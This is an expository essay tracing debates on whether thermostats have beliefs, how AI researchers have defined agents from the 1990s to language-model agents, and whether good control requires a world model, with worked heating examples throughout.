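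Some of Searle's colleagues at Berkeley replied that the whole system understands Chinese, even though the person in it does not. Searle thought that this standard would also credit the stomach with understanding, since under some description it processes information too. Against McCarthy's claim that thermostats have beliefs, he wrote that the study of the mind starts with the fact that people have beliefs and that thermostats, telephones and adding machines don't, so a theory that denies this is false. He argued that the study aims to learn what distinguishes minds from thermostats and livers, but that if McCarthy is right, "the mind is everywhere". He asked his readers to think hard for one minute about what it would take for a "hunk of metal on the wall" to have real beliefs, the kind that can be nervous, dogmatic or superstitious.

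Searle admitted that he was asserting without argument that thermostats have no beliefs. Most people would agree with him, but McCarthy disputed exactly that claim, so asserting it cannot refute McCarthy.

McCarthy replied in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980) that he had never said all machinery has beliefs, and that telephones, light switches and calculators do not. He ascribed beliefs only to systems for which doing so is the best way to express what somebody knows about them, and he thought this was sometimes true of a thermostat. For example, an adult can tell a child that holding a candle under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot, so that it turns off the furnace. The child understands what will happen because he or she already knows about fooling and thinking.

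This answers the charge that the mind is everywhere. But Searle had also insisted that the distinction between mental and non-mental systems must lie in the systems themselves, not in the observer, and "what somebody knows" depends on the observer. Dennett's objective patterns answer that demand better, as does Bennett's unity condition, which separates thermostats from animals by what they do, without requiring a believer to be made of living tissue.

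Searle would not have accepted behaviour as the test, however rich it became. Colleagues at Yale had suggested putting the computer inside a robot with a camera, arms and legs, which is close to Dennett's improved thermostat. In reply, Searle imagined the person with the rulebook inside the robot. Some of the symbols come from the camera and others move the legs, but the person doesn't know this and still understands nothing but the rules. Searle agreed that people would find it irresistible to credit such a robot with a mind if it behaved like a human, but he thought they should stop once they learned that a program was producing the behaviour.

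McCarthy thought the person inside the Chinese room was the wrong place to look for understanding. He compared the person to Mr Hyde and the Chinese-speaking process to Dr Jekyll, and held that Jekyll could understand Chinese even though Hyde did not. He also thought a machine could have beliefs even if people knew how it worked, and had chosen the thermostat as an example because everyone knows how it works. Searle instead required causal powers equal to the brain's, and left it to experiment to determine which other materials might have them. He did not say what those powers are, so nobody could test a machine for them.

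### Dretske on indication and learning

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), the American philosopher Fred Dretske also denied that thermostats have beliefs, but his reason concerned how their parts came to do what they do. He began with indication, which requires no mind. The curve of a thermostat's metal strip varies with the room's temperature, so it indicates that temperature, as tree rings indicate a tree's age. Indication in this sense cannot be false, because if something breaks the link between the strip and the room, the strip stops indicating the room's temperature.

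A part can have the function of indicating something, and it can fail to do so. An engineer who builds a bimetallic strip into a thermostat gives the strip the function of indicating room temperature. If the strip bends the wrong way, it misrepresents the temperature.

Dretske then asked why the strip's bending starts the boiler. The evening chill, which he called the triggering cause, explains why the boiler starts now, but not why bending starts a boiler rather than ringing a bell. It starts the boiler because an engineer connected the strip to it, which Dretske called the structuring cause. The engineer did so because the strip indicates temperature. So what the strip indicates helps explain the thermostat's behaviour, but only through the engineer's knowledge of it.

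An animal that learns can link a brain state to a movement without anyone else making the connection. Suppose a state C in its brain occurs when some condition F is present, and C at first has no effect on how the animal moves. If a movement M brings a reward only when F is present, learning will strengthen the link from C to M. A state that occurred at random would not have gained this link. C now causes M because it indicates F, and through this learning it acquires the function of indicating F, which for Dretske makes it a simple belief.

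Fred Dretske extended the argument to plants in *Machines, Plants and Animals* (1999), a paper on the origins of agency. The scarlet gilia, a mountain wildflower, changes from red to white in midsummer, when the hummingbirds that pollinate it leave and it needs to attract moths. An internal state of the plant responds to the season and causes the change. Natural selection set up this link, as the engineer did in the thermostat. Selection explains why there are gilias with this link, but what the internal state indicates has not shaped anything during an individual plant's life.

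Dretske's contrasting example was a bird that eats a poisonous monarch butterfly and vomits. The next day it sees a viceroy, a harmless butterfly that looks much the same, and flies away. The bird's own bad experience created the link between what it sees and what it does, so Dretske held that it flies away for a reason. Hans Jonas had similarly complained that a torpedo serves a purpose without having one, though he thought this was because it has no needs.

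Dretske's account does not exclude machines. Samuel's checkers program adjusted its own weights as it gained experience, so it comes closer to Dretske's standard than a thermostat does. Oddly, the account also implies that an exact copy of the bird would flee from the same butterflies without having any beliefs. The copy would have no past experience, so it would have no belief until it had learned something for itself.

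Dennett argued against making learning the foundation and preferred evolution. Bennett thought either would do. Someone who has watched an animal run, swim and climb for food will expect it to dig for food too, and needs a reason to think the pattern is not a coincidence. That reason could be that its ancestors survived because their various mechanisms fed them, or that the animal has learned what works. If Bennett is right, Dretske cannot exclude the gilia just because it never learned. But a plant with one fixed response to the season would still fail the unity condition.

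### A candle under the thermostat

Suppose a thermostat is set to 20 degrees, the room is at 18 and the boiler is running. A child holds a candle under the thermostat, its metal strip warms to 25 degrees, and the boiler stops while the room gets colder. McCarthy, Dennett, Searle and Dretske would all have predicted this, but they disagree about whether anything has made an error.

By McCarthy's criteria, a thermostat heated by a candle falsely believes that the room is too hot. This description helps a child see that taking the candle away will fix the problem. But the criteria also seem to allow a description in which the thermostat wants its strip, rather than the room, to be at the right temperature, and correctly believes that the strip is too hot. This second description has the same number of beliefs and fits the same behaviour, but involves no error. McCarthy accepted that his criteria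 might not select a single set of beliefs, though he expected serious ambiguity to be rare in practice. The thermostat looks like one of the rare cases, and people prefer the first description because they care about the room.

For Dennett, the thermostat's state is about the room because the thermostat is attached to that room and its boiler. A wrong reading is therefore an error, but only in a very weak sense, because Dennett held that false beliefs arise against a background of true ones, and a thermostat has almost no other beliefs. His improved thermostat would also have an eye. If its temperature-sensing strip read 25 degrees while the eye saw people shivering, the thermostat could use the conflict to discount the strip's reading.

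Searle would say that a thermostat "fooled" into switching off the heating has no false belief, because it has no beliefs at all. A piece of metal got hot and a switch opened. Searle thought that people call such devices knowing or perceptive because tools extend their owners' purposes, and on his view "fooling" the thermostat is the same kind of metaphor. Only a person could be mistaken here, such as someone upstairs who still believes that the heating is on.

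On Dretske's account, a thermostat's strip that bends above a candle misrepresents the temperature of the room, because its job is to indicate that temperature. The error is real, but it depends on the job the engineer gave the strip. If a manufacturer had sold the same strip as a flame detector, the same bend above the same candle would be correct. A bird that flees from a viceroy butterfly, by contrast, is mistaken regardless of what anyone wants from the bird.

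## The agent as the basic unit of artificial intelligence, 1986–2026

While philosophers argued about whether thermostats have beliefs, AI researchers went back to building machines that sense and act. In *Intelligent agents*, Wooldridge and Jennings (1995) were surprised that mainstream AI had paid so little attention to agents until the mid to late 1980s, since the field can be defined as the attempt to build them.

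Programs that reasoned with symbols had trouble keeping up with changes in the world. Wooldridge's lecture slides *Intelligent Agents* describe two difficulties. A robot must turn camera images into an accurate symbolic description and then reason about that description, both in time for the result to be useful. If a robot spends a minute planning a route across a kitchen, somebody may move a chair before it sets off. From 1986, Rodney Brooks responded by building robots that connected sensing to movement with almost no reasoning in between. Other researchers combined the two approaches. Ferguson's TouringMachines had one layer that reacted immediately using fixed rules, one that modelled other agents and one that made plans, with control rules to settle conflicts between the layers.

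### Weak and strong notions of an agent

The word "agent" spread faster than any agreement about its meaning. Wooldridge and Jennings repeat a remark by the computer scientist Carl Hewitt that the question "what is an agent?" embarrasses agent researchers just as "what is intelligence?" embarrasses AI researchers. They offered two answers. On the weak notion, an agent is a computer system with four properties:

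- Autonomy: it works without people's direct intervention and has some control over its own actions and internal state.
- Social ability: it communicates with other agents, and possibly with people, in some kind of language.
- Reactivity: it perceives its environment and responds to changes in good time.
- Pro-activeness: it takes the initiative in pursuit of goals and does not only respond.

The strong notion adds that designers think of the system, or build it, in terms usually reserved for people, such as belief, intention and obligation. McCarthy had used beliefs to describe existing machines, but Yoav Shoham's programming language AGENT0 let programmers use them as parts to build with. A programmer could write a rule that made an agent commit itself to a requested task if it believed that the sender was a friend, that it could do the task and that it had no other commitment at that time.

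A thermostat has at most two of the four weak properties. It works by itself between adjustments and reacts to the temperature, but it has no language and does nothing on its own initiative. It does not meet the strong notion either. Shoham had pointed out that one could consistently describe a light switch as a cooperative agent that transmits current whenever it believes people want it to, but this description "does not buy us anything" because everyone has a simpler mechanical one. Wooldridge and Jennings concluded that an agent is a system whose simplest consistent description requires Dennett's intentional stance, and a heating engineer can describe a thermostat without it.

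Wooldridge's later teaching was less strict about what counts as an agent. *COMP310 Chapter 2* (Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne, 2013) counts the thermostat as an agent with the delegated goal of maintaining room temperature, but an uninteresting one because its decisions are trivial.

### Agents and ordinary programs

Franklin and Graesser wrote *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* (1996) to answer colleagues who said that agents sounded just like computer programs. They compared about a dozen definitions and found many of them too broad. One of the best known comes from *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook, which defines an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. If receiving input counts as perceiving and producing output counts as acting, every program is an agent.

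Franklin and Graesser proposed a narrower definition, in which an autonomous agent is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time, pursues its own agenda, and affects what it will sense in the future. A payroll program does not qualify, because its payslips do not normally change the data it reads next month, and because it runs once and then "goes into a coma" until someone calls it again. An ordinary spell checker fails for the same reasons, but one that corrects mistakes as a person types might qualify. A thermostat and a bacterium also qualify, a result Franklin and Graesser accepted with the comment that "strange things sometimes happen at the extremes".

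The requirement that excludes the payroll program amounts to a closed feedback loop. A heater controlled only by a timer would fail it, but adding a thermostat would let the heater pass. The definition requires little beyond feedback, since a system can easily be made to run continuously and its agenda counts as its "own" even if a designer put it there. Hans Jonas would have said that such an agenda still belongs to the designer.

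The definition is also hard to reconcile with a table in the same paper, according to which every agent is goal-oriented, meaning that it "does not simply act in response to the environment". A thermostat can fairly be described as doing just that. Franklin and Graesser admitted that their class was too large to be useful without subdivisions. One scheme they discuss, by Brustoloni, puts thermostats among "regulation agents", which always have a response and neither plan nor learn.

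### Five agents heat a flat

Russell and Norvig called their definition "a tool for analyzing systems" and did not intend it to divide the world into agents and everything else. Their textbook sorts agents into five types by how they choose what to do. The types are easiest to compare on a single task, here keeping a flat comfortable at the lowest cost.

Suppose the flat stays at 16 degrees when the heating is off. A 4-kilowatt electric boiler takes two hours to heat it to 20 degrees, and then 1 kilowatt keeps it there. Electricity costs 10p per kilowatt-hour until four in the afternoon and 30p afterwards. The owner comes home at six and likes the flat to be at 20 degrees.

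A **simple reflex agent** maps its current input directly to an action by fixed rules. One that controls heating might turn on the boiler whenever the thermometer reads below 20 degrees, even if the flat is empty all day. An ordinary thermostat is slightly more complex because the position of its contact works as one bit of memory. If the boiler starts at 19.5 degrees and stops at 20.5, then at 20 degrees it may be on or off, depending on which limit the room reached last.

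A **model-based reflex agent** keeps track of things it cannot currently sense, using knowledge of how the world changes and what its own actions do. It still chooses its actions by rules. A thermostat of this kind has no sensor on the radiators, but it keeps track of how long it has been heating them. After an hour of heating, it switches off at 19.5 degrees and the heat stored in the radiators finishes warming the room, so the temperature overshoots less.

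A **goal-based agent** uses its model to predict the results of possible actions. Given the goal of 20 degrees at six o'clock, it predicts that turning the heating on at five would be too late and that four would be early enough. Turning it on at two and holding the temperature would meet the goal equally well, because a goal is either met or not.

A **utility-based agent** can rank outcomes, so it can compare these plans:

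| Plan | Electricity used | Cost | Temperature at six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat from four to six | 8 units at 30p | £2.40 | 20 degrees |
| Heat from two to four, then hold | 8 units at 10p and 2 at 30p | £1.40 | 20 degrees |
| Heat from two to four, then switch off | 8 units at 10p | £0.80 | 19 degrees |

The goal-based agent accepts either of the first two plans and rejects the third. The utility-based agent prefers the second to the first, and it prefers the third to both if the owner would pay less than 60p to avoid a missing degree. It can also allow for uncertainty by weighting each outcome by its probability. If the owner works late every other evening and would not notice the missing degree on those evenings, the threshold rises to £1.20.

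A **learning agent** improves whichever of these methods it uses. In January the flat reaches only 18 degrees by six. The agent's critic compares this result with an external standard, and its learning element increases the estimated warm-up time. Its problem generator suggests experiments, such as leaving the heating off one afternoon to measure how fast the flat cools. Dubberly Design Office's *Intelligent Agents, Multi-Agent Systems, & Cybernetics* (2024) describes learning as a second feedback loop above the first, and compares it to a person who finds a room too cold at 68°F and turns the thermostat up to 70°F. Ashby's homeostat also had a second loop, but it stepped blindly to a new setting, whereas a learning agent uses the failure to decide what to change.

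AI researchers therefore expected better agents to have memory, prediction, trade-offs and learning in addition to feedback, but did not require these for something to count as an agent. None of the five types chooses its own ends. Each serves the owner's comfort and money, so even the learning agent need not belong to the class that Ackoff called purposeful.

### The language-model loop

Since 2023, "agent" has mostly meant a large language model (a program trained on text to produce more text) that can operate other software. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Dias Ferreira, 2026) traces this design to a few systems from 2022 and 2023. ReAct alternated written reasoning with actions, Toolformer learned when to use a tool, Reflexion generated critiques of its failed attempts before trying again, and Voyager wrote and stored new skills.

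The owner of the flat might type a request for an agent of this kind to keep the place comfortable this week for as little money as possible. An ordinary program passes the request to the model, along with descriptions of tools for reading the thermometer, looking up electricity prices and setting the boiler. When the model writes a request to use a tool, the program runs the tool and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. If the thermometer shows 12 degrees, the model may drop its plan and message the owner to check whether a window is open. The cycle repeats until the model writes that it has finished or the program reaches a limit.

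An agent works in a closed loop, because the result of each action helps determine the next one, and this lets it correct its mistakes. *Validity Is What You Need* (Benthall and Clark, 2025) gives the example of an agent that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time and so completes four steps correctly only 66 per cent of the time (0.9⁴). That calculation assumes that the agent never notices a mistake. If it checked each result and repaired half its errors, each step would succeed 95 per cent of the time and the whole task 81 per cent of the time.

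A language-model agent's control loop differs from a thermostat's in three ways. First, its goal is in ordinary language. A ship's heading error is a number, so Minorsky could calculate when his steering system would be stable, but "comfortable" has to be interpreted before anyone can judge how far a flat is from it. Second, the model can divide a task into steps and revise them. The General Problem Solver did this too, but it relied on a table of differences and methods that its programmers had written for each subject. Third, nobody lists all the possible actions in advance. A thermostat can only switch the boiler on or off, whereas a designer who gives a language model an email tool allows it to send any email, and a tool that runs code allows far more.

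### The dispute over definitions

The new systems revived the 1990s argument about what counts as an agent. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared descriptions of agents from research and marketing and found the word applied to everything from answering a single question to multi-step customer support. Some definitions centred on the person, others on the computer system or the workflow, and not all of them distinguished autonomous systems from merely automatic ones. The paper proposed defining an agent as software "capable of creating context-specific plans in non-deterministic environments", which would exclude a thermostat because it makes no plans.

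They also graded systems by how much a learned model controls the program around it. The last column gives examples of their scale applied to the flat.

| Level | What the model controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing in the program's flow | Summarizes the heating bill |
| Router | Which of the fixed paths the program takes | Sends a complaint to the heating or the plumbing department |
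| Tool call | Which function runs, and with what settings | Sets the boiler to 19 degrees |
| Multi-step agent | What happens next and when to stop | Looks after the flat for a week |
| Fully autonomous agent | New code, which it writes and runs | Writes its own program to control the boiler |

Mitchell and colleagues argue that risks to people grow as users give up control, and that nobody should build the last kind of system on their scale. The scale suits that argument better than it suits the question of agency, because it measures who controls the program. A router can move up a level without receiving any feedback on the results of its choices.

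Botti (2025), in *Agentic AI and Multiagentic*, considers much of the new vocabulary unnecessary. In Botti's view, "agentic AI" is a new label for the agents that Wooldridge and Jennings described, and people who use it risk rediscovering decades of work on how agents communicate, negotiate and coordinate. Botti uses a thermostat as a simple example of an agent. Benthall and Clark hold that today's systems are new. They define agentic AI as a way of delivering software that performs several steps inside a business, which has little to do with sensing or goals. Under their definition, a robot that explored the deep sea by itself would not count.

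Botti is right about the concepts. The four properties from 1995 fit the new agents well, and Mitchell and colleagues say much the same. But the old theory did not produce a machine that could take on an unfamiliar task from a sentence of English. Dias Ferreira points out that language models removed the need to write a formal description of each subject by hand. This greatly changes what an agent can do, even if it leaves the definition unchanged.

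Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, set a stricter standard for agency: a system must generate actions towards an objective, represent how its actions lead to outcomes, and adapt when that relationship changes. The thermostat meets only the first condition. If someone swapped its wires so that "heat" turned on the cooling, it would cool a cold room indefinitely. The homeostat could recover from a reversed connection, so it meets the third condition better than the thermostat, but it did not represent what its settings would do. Miehling and colleagues rate a language model by itself below a self-driving car on the second condition, because they think the language model stores correlations between prompts and responses, while the car models what steering and braking will do.

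### Acting when told and deciding whether to act

Dias Ferreira thinks most of these definitions miss the earlier question of whether to do anything at all. Within a few minutes, a personal assistant might learn that an important system at its owner's workplace has raised an alarm, that relatives are writing about something at the children's school, and that the owner has been sitting still since morning. An assistant that interrupts the owner for each of these has noticed everything and still done badly. If the relatives' messages said a child was on the way to hospital, those messages should come first. Most current agents never face this choice, because a request, a schedule or some other outside event starts them.

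The paper scores systems on nine baseline elements, with half a point for any that is partly present. Five are compulsory for an agent: lasting intentions, perception, a judgement of how much the situation matters, a choice among permitted actions, and feedback that leads to revision. The thermostat scores two points out of nine, or 22 per cent, which is below the minimum. It gets half a point for feedback because it senses the effects of its own switching but does not change its later behaviour as a result. It gets nothing for judging the situation because it only compares a reading with a threshold. Dias Ferreira calls it a "delegated system", one that works under its owner's authority without being an agent.

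A chatbot with no memory scores 33 per cent, which is also too low to qualify as an agent. A chat assistant with memory and tools qualifies at 39 per cent, as does a coding agent at 56 per cent. Both start only when told to, so under this scheme a system can be an agent without deciding whether to act, though making that decision would make it a more complete one.

These scores are one theorist's judgements, not measurements. A scheduled automation rule that does not sense the effects of its actions also scores 22 per cent, so the total does not distinguish a closed loop from an open one. The verdict on thermostats depends almost entirely on the judgement requirement, under which a system must draw on something beyond its current input and weigh the situation by degrees. An on-off thermostat clearly fails this requirement, but Minorsky's three-term controller is harder to classify, because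 it responds more strongly to larger errors and its integral term draws on past ones. One could object that a fixed formula does not weigh anything, but the requirement would then need a definition of weighing.

### Agency without intelligence

Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence*, claim that current AI has agency but not intelligence. They set three conditions for agency, measuring uncertainty in bits. First, the information a system acts on must leave some uncertainty about its action, which they call choice. Second, knowing the action must help to predict the resulting state beyond what that information already predicts. Third, predicting the resulting state from the information and action must be harder or easier than inferring the information and action from the resulting state.

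Intelligence also requires learning, monitoring how well the interaction is going, and changing what the system can sense, do and bring about. To measure the interaction, they use

P = MI(S, A; S′) / (H(S) + H(A) + H(S′))

where MI is the information that the state and action together share with the outcome. In any non-quantum system P is at most one half. It came to 0.48 for a double pendulum, which takes no actions, and 0.33 for learned controllers running a simulated robot called HalfCheetah. P and its related measures work well as an alarm. Across 168 trials in which the researchers disturbed the robot or its surroundings, they detected 89 per cent of the disturbances, against 44 per cent for a monitor that watched only the robot's reward.

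The formula gives odd results as a test of agency because its choice condition detects randomness, which is different from choosing for a reason. A thermostat with a fixed rule fails the condition because its state determines its action. If a worn contact made it do the wrong thing at random one time in a hundred, there would be about 0.08 bits of uncertainty in its action, and it would pass. A language model set always to choose the most likely next word would fail.

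The claim about intelligence is also too broad. Besides the simulated robots, the researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, in conversations with three larger ones. They found no self-monitoring in either kind of system because neither calculates P, and no adaptation because designers or users had fixed what each could sense and do. But a coding agent that reads a failed test and changes its plan monitors its work by another measure, and an agent that writes itself a new tool, as Voyager did, expands what it can do. The experiments therefore do not show that such agents lack intelligence, even under a definition close to the paper's own.

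### Agents that start unprompted

In 1995 Wooldridge and Jennings imagined a digital assistant that sees an email accepting its owner's conference paper and, "without prompting", starts looking into travel. They did not claim that such systems were just around the corner, but researchers now test assistants for this kind of initiative. Dias Ferreira describes two such tests, ProAgentBench and ProactBench. ProAgentBench uses sessions with real users and separately scores an assistant's choices of when and how to help. ProactBench covers needs the user has not stated.

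Starting unprompted is not enough to meet Dias Ferreira's standard, though, since a thermostat does it every time the room cools. Suppose a program woke an agent once an hour to check whether anything in the inbox needed attention. The schedule would determine when the agent checked, but the model would decide whether to act. That decision would count as judgement if the model weighed each message against information about its owner's plans, but not if it only matched the sender's name against a list.

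A record of the agent's actions could not show which of these had happened, because both methods might produce the same reply. An evaluator would also need cases where the agent should wait, such as the same message arriving once on a free afternoon and once during a funeral. Dias Ferreira proposes a fuller set of tests that would include such cases and count both unwanted and missed interventions, but leaves building them to future work.

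## Whether good control requires a model of the world, 1970–2026

Miehling and colleagues require an agent to represent how its actions lead to outcomes. This is one version of the common claim that agents have a world model and controllers do not. A world model is internal information that a system can use to predict how its surroundings will change, including in response to its own actions. Ross Ashby, who built the homeostat, came to believe that anything that regulates well must be a model of what it regulates. If he was right, a good thermostat has a model too, so having one cannot be what makes something an agent.

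### The good regulator theorem

Engineers designing a controller for a complicated system, such as the traffic around an airport, often began by modelling it, but nobody had shown that a model was necessary. Conant and Ashby (1970) set out to prove that it was in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*.

In their set-up, a disturbance changes the state of a system, a regulator responds, and the state and the response together determine the outcome. Regulation succeeds if the entropy of the outcomes is as low as possible. Entropy measures how widely outcomes are spread, and it is zero if the outcome is always the same. Take a room with a window that may be open or shut and a heater with two settings:

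| | Low heat | High heat |
|---|---|---|
| Window shut | 20 degrees | 24 degrees |
| Window open | 16 degrees | 20 degrees |

A regulator that sets the heat low when the window is shut and high when it is open always produces 20 degrees. When Conant and Ashby call the regulator a model of the system, they mean only that the state of the window determines its setting.

To prove this, suppose that when the window is open, a regulator sometimes chooses low heat, which brings the room to 16 degrees, and sometimes high heat, which brings it to 20. If it always chose the setting whose outcome is more common overall, the outcomes would have lower entropy. A regulator that minimizes this entropy therefore never mixes responses to the same state if they lead to different outcomes. It might still choose at random between two identical heaters, but without that unnecessary randomness, it has exactly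 one response to each state of the system.

Conant and Ashby's theorem is weaker than their paper's title suggests. They acknowledged that some of the best regulators are not models, but called them "unnecessarily complex". Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) raise a more serious objection in *General agents contain world models*: a regulator can count as a model even if it responds to every state in the same way. If opening a window made no difference to a room's temperature, a heater stuck on low would count as a model of the window. Conant and Ashby's definition of success is also odd. They measure success by how low the entropy of the outcome is, so a heater that holds a room at 35 degrees counts as better than one that lets it drift between 19 and 21.

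Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, adds that the proof gives the regulator the state of the system directly, so the regulator never has to infer it. In Wentworth's repaired theorem, information arrives in two rounds, and the regulator can keep only a summary of the first. For example, a person might read a weather forecast in the morning and be offered a bet on rain in the evening. If the bet is always at even odds, they only need to remember whether rain is more likely than not. If the bet could be at any odds, they need to remember the probability itself, because any two probabilities call for different decisions at some odds. Similarly, if the second round can set a wide enough range of tasks, the smallest summary that still allows the best decisions is a full set of probabilities for the state of the system, which is much more deserving of the name "model" than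 a heater setting is.

Conant and Ashby were not mainly thinking of thermostats. They called correction by error "primitive and demonstrably inferior" because it can begin only after an error has occurred. A cow's brain has a centre that generates heat when its blood cools, but cold air on its skin starts the heating before the blood has cooled. This early response depends on a link between cold skin and future heat loss. A thermostat needs no such link because it acts only after the room has cooled.

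### Holding a rudder with no error

Control engineers have a stricter result, the internal model principle, which Bruce Francis and W. M. Wonham published in 1976. In *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, Wonham (2018) states informally that a good controller contains a model of whatever generates the signals it has to track. "Good" here means that the error goes to zero, even when the properties of the equipment change somewhat.

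The integral term in Minorsky's steering law is an example. It is a running total of the heading error, so it stays constant when the error is zero and can hold the rudder over against a steady wind. The integral term is a model of the wind in the sense that it can stay constant as the wind does. If the wind kept strengthening at a constant rate, the rudder angle would have to keep growing to hold the error at zero, which would require a second integral term.

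So at least one ordinary feedback controller has to contain a model, even though it has only one goal. But the model is very small. It copies how the wind behaves over time and includes nothing about how the ship would respond to the rudder. The principle applies only when the error has to fall to zero. Without the integral term, the ship in the earlier example settled 6 degrees off course, and stronger correction would have reduced the offset without any model of the wind. An on-off thermostat, which never settles at its setpoint, doesn't need a model either. Wonham writes that the principle represents only a primitive "intelligence" and leaves learning and problem solving open.

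### Control without models

Rodney Brooks thought that robots could do almost entirely without models. In *Intelligence without representation* (1991), he argued that the world is its own best model, because a robot that needs to locate a chair can look. One of his group's robots, Herbert, collected empty drink cans from offices. The part that found a can and drove up to it sent the arm no signal that a can was there. The arm started to reach when the wheels stopped turning, and the hand closed when something came between its fingers. Herbert had no map of where the can was, so no stored description became out of date if someone moved it.

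Richens and colleagues think later systems have largely supported Brooks, since agents trained without an explicit model now handle a wide range of tasks. They also cite growing evidence that such agents learn models that nobody built into them.

The philosopher Tim van Gelder made a more radical argument in *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995). He compared two governors for a steam engine. One repeatedly measures the engine's speed, compares it with the target speed, calculates a correction and adjusts the valve. The other, Watt's, has spinning balls linked to the valve and does the job without any of these steps. Van Gelder denied that even the angle of its arms represents the engine's speed. The angle matches the speed only when the engine is running steadily. The rest of the time, the angle and the speed continuously change each other, and he thought "representation"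 was too simple a word for that relationship. He suggested that much of human thinking might be more like Watt's governor than like a computer program.

William Bechtel replied to van Gelder in 1998 that the angle of the governor's arms does represent the engine's speed. The valve needs to open and close according to that speed, and it can do so only because the angle stands in for it. The lag that van Gelder pointed out only makes the representation slightly late. Bechtel seems right, and Dretske's account of indication would support him. But the governor still has no world model, because the angle carries information only about the engine's present speed and not about what will happen if the valve opens.

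Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio had raised a different objection in 1994, one to the whole style of argument. Governors and can-collecting robots are always in contact with what they deal with. People also think about things that are absent or might never happen, such as next year's holiday or the consequences of selling a house, and the world cannot serve as its own model of these. Brooks's robots are therefore good evidence that a machine can act sensibly without a model, but only on tasks where it can keep sensing what it is dealing with.

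### What a thermostat believes between 19 and 25 degrees

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (2025), Virgo, Biehl and colleagues try to reconcile Ashby with robots like these. They prove that an observer can interpret anything that regulates as having beliefs about its environment and updating them from what it senses. The proof assumes nothing else about the regulator, but it covers only deterministic systems that change in discrete steps.

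They start with a *good set*, which contains every combination of regulator state and environment state that the observer counts as success. In their example of a thermostat that should keep a room between 19 and 25 degrees, the good set contains every combination in which the room's temperature is in that range.

To work this through, suppose the room warms by one degree a minute with the heating on and cools by one degree a minute with it off. The thermostat turns the heating on when the room reaches 20 degrees and off when it reaches 24. If the room is at 25 degrees with the heating on, all is well now, but in a minute it will be at 26. Being in the good set is therefore not enough. A *regulating set* is a part of the good set that the system never leaves once it is inside, and it must contain at least one combination. In this example, the thermostat's normal cycle is a regulating set:

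- heating on, with the room at 20, 21, 22 or 23 degrees
- heating off, with the room at 21, 22, 23 or 24 degrees

The beliefs come from this list. When the heating is on, the observer says that the thermostat believes the room is from 20 to 23 degrees. After a minute of heating, someone who believed this would conclude that the room must now be from 21 to 24. If the sensor shows 24, the heating goes off and the thermostat's new belief is "21 to 24". This is vaguer than the sensor's exact reading, but Virgo and colleagues allow a regulator to forget. If the sensor shows that the room has not reached 24, the heating stays on and the belief is still "20 to 23", which is also correct.

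The observer could have chosen a larger regulating set, with the heating on from 19 to 24 degrees and off from 20 to 25, which would give the same thermostat slightly vaguer beliefs. Neither choice is uniquely correct. The observer also decides what counts as the thermostat and what it is trying to do, so the beliefs depend as much on the observer as on the machine. This mathematical approach resembles Dennett's intentional stance, and Virgo and colleagues agree with Dennett that the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real.

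McCarthy's thermostat could believe that the room was too cold. On this account, a thermostat always believes that the temperature is good while it is regulating, because every temperature it considers possible has to lie within the good set.

The theorem also applies to a doorstop, which has only one state and therefore one unchanging belief, that the door is where it should be. Virgo and colleagues call this model trivial. They put a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue, at the other extreme. A two-state thermostat is barely above the doorstop. Since everything that regulates has a model in this sense, having one cannot distinguish agents from controllers. The amount a model changes with experience might distinguish them, but Virgo and colleagues do not yet have a way to measure it. They also reject Conant and Ashby's advice to designers, because a designer need not model anything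 to build a good regulator whose model is trivial.

### Reading a model from an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues asked what an agent must have learned if it can carry out many different instructions. Their environment has a finite number of states, each of which the agent can reach from any other. The agent always sees the current state, and its actions lead to each next state with fixed probabilities. They define a world model as an estimate of these probabilities.

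The agent receives goals made of steps, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher. A goal can also offer alternatives, such as repairing a machine or finding an engineer. A goal's depth, n, is the number of steps in its longest alternative. For any goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its maximum failure rate, a form of what researchers call regret. If the best possible agent would succeed 80 per cent of the time and δ is 0.1, this one must succeed at least 72 per cent of the time.

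Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can give such an agent goals and watch what it does can work out the probabilities, without looking inside the agent or at the environment. Suppose a robot lives in a building with a stiff door that opens on 30 per cent of pushes. A questioner who doesn't know this figure gives the robot a goal with two alternatives: step left and then push the door ten times so that it opens at most twice, or step right and then push it ten times so that it opens more than twice. The robot cannot control how often the door opens, so it can only choose the likelier alternative with its first step. The chance of at most two openings is 38 per cent, so a perfect robot steps right. She then sets the same goal with three in place of two. The chance of at most three openings is 65 per cent, so the robot steps left. Its choice switches at three out of ten, so she estimates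 the probability at 0.3.

An imperfect robot may switch a little too early or too late. If p is the true probability, the error in the estimate is at most

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For the door, with δ at 0.1 and n at 101, the maximum error is about 0.07. Making the goals about four times as long halves it. An agent with only a tenth of the best possible success rate gives the same accuracy if its goals are about nine times as long. Estimates for rare events are less useful. If an event happens once in a thousand tries, the same δ and n give a maximum error of about 0.005, nearly five times the event's probability, so the agent may never have learned about it.

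Richens and colleagues prove, however, that if every goal concerns only the state immediately after the next action, an observer can infer nothing about the probabilities of outcomes from even a perfect agent's choices. Such an agent needs to know only which action is best, and pushing may be the best way to open a door whether it works 30 per cent of the time or 90.

The researchers also trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents did not meet the assumptions, because at every depth they failed completely at some goals. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals, an encouraging result although the environment was tiny.

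The theorem establishes that the agent's pattern of choices contains the information, but not that the agent uses it to plan, as Richens and colleagues acknowledge. "Contains a world model" is therefore a weaker claim than it sounds. It is still much stronger than Conant and Ashby's claim, because an agent that responds to every goal in the same way could not meet the theorem's conditions.

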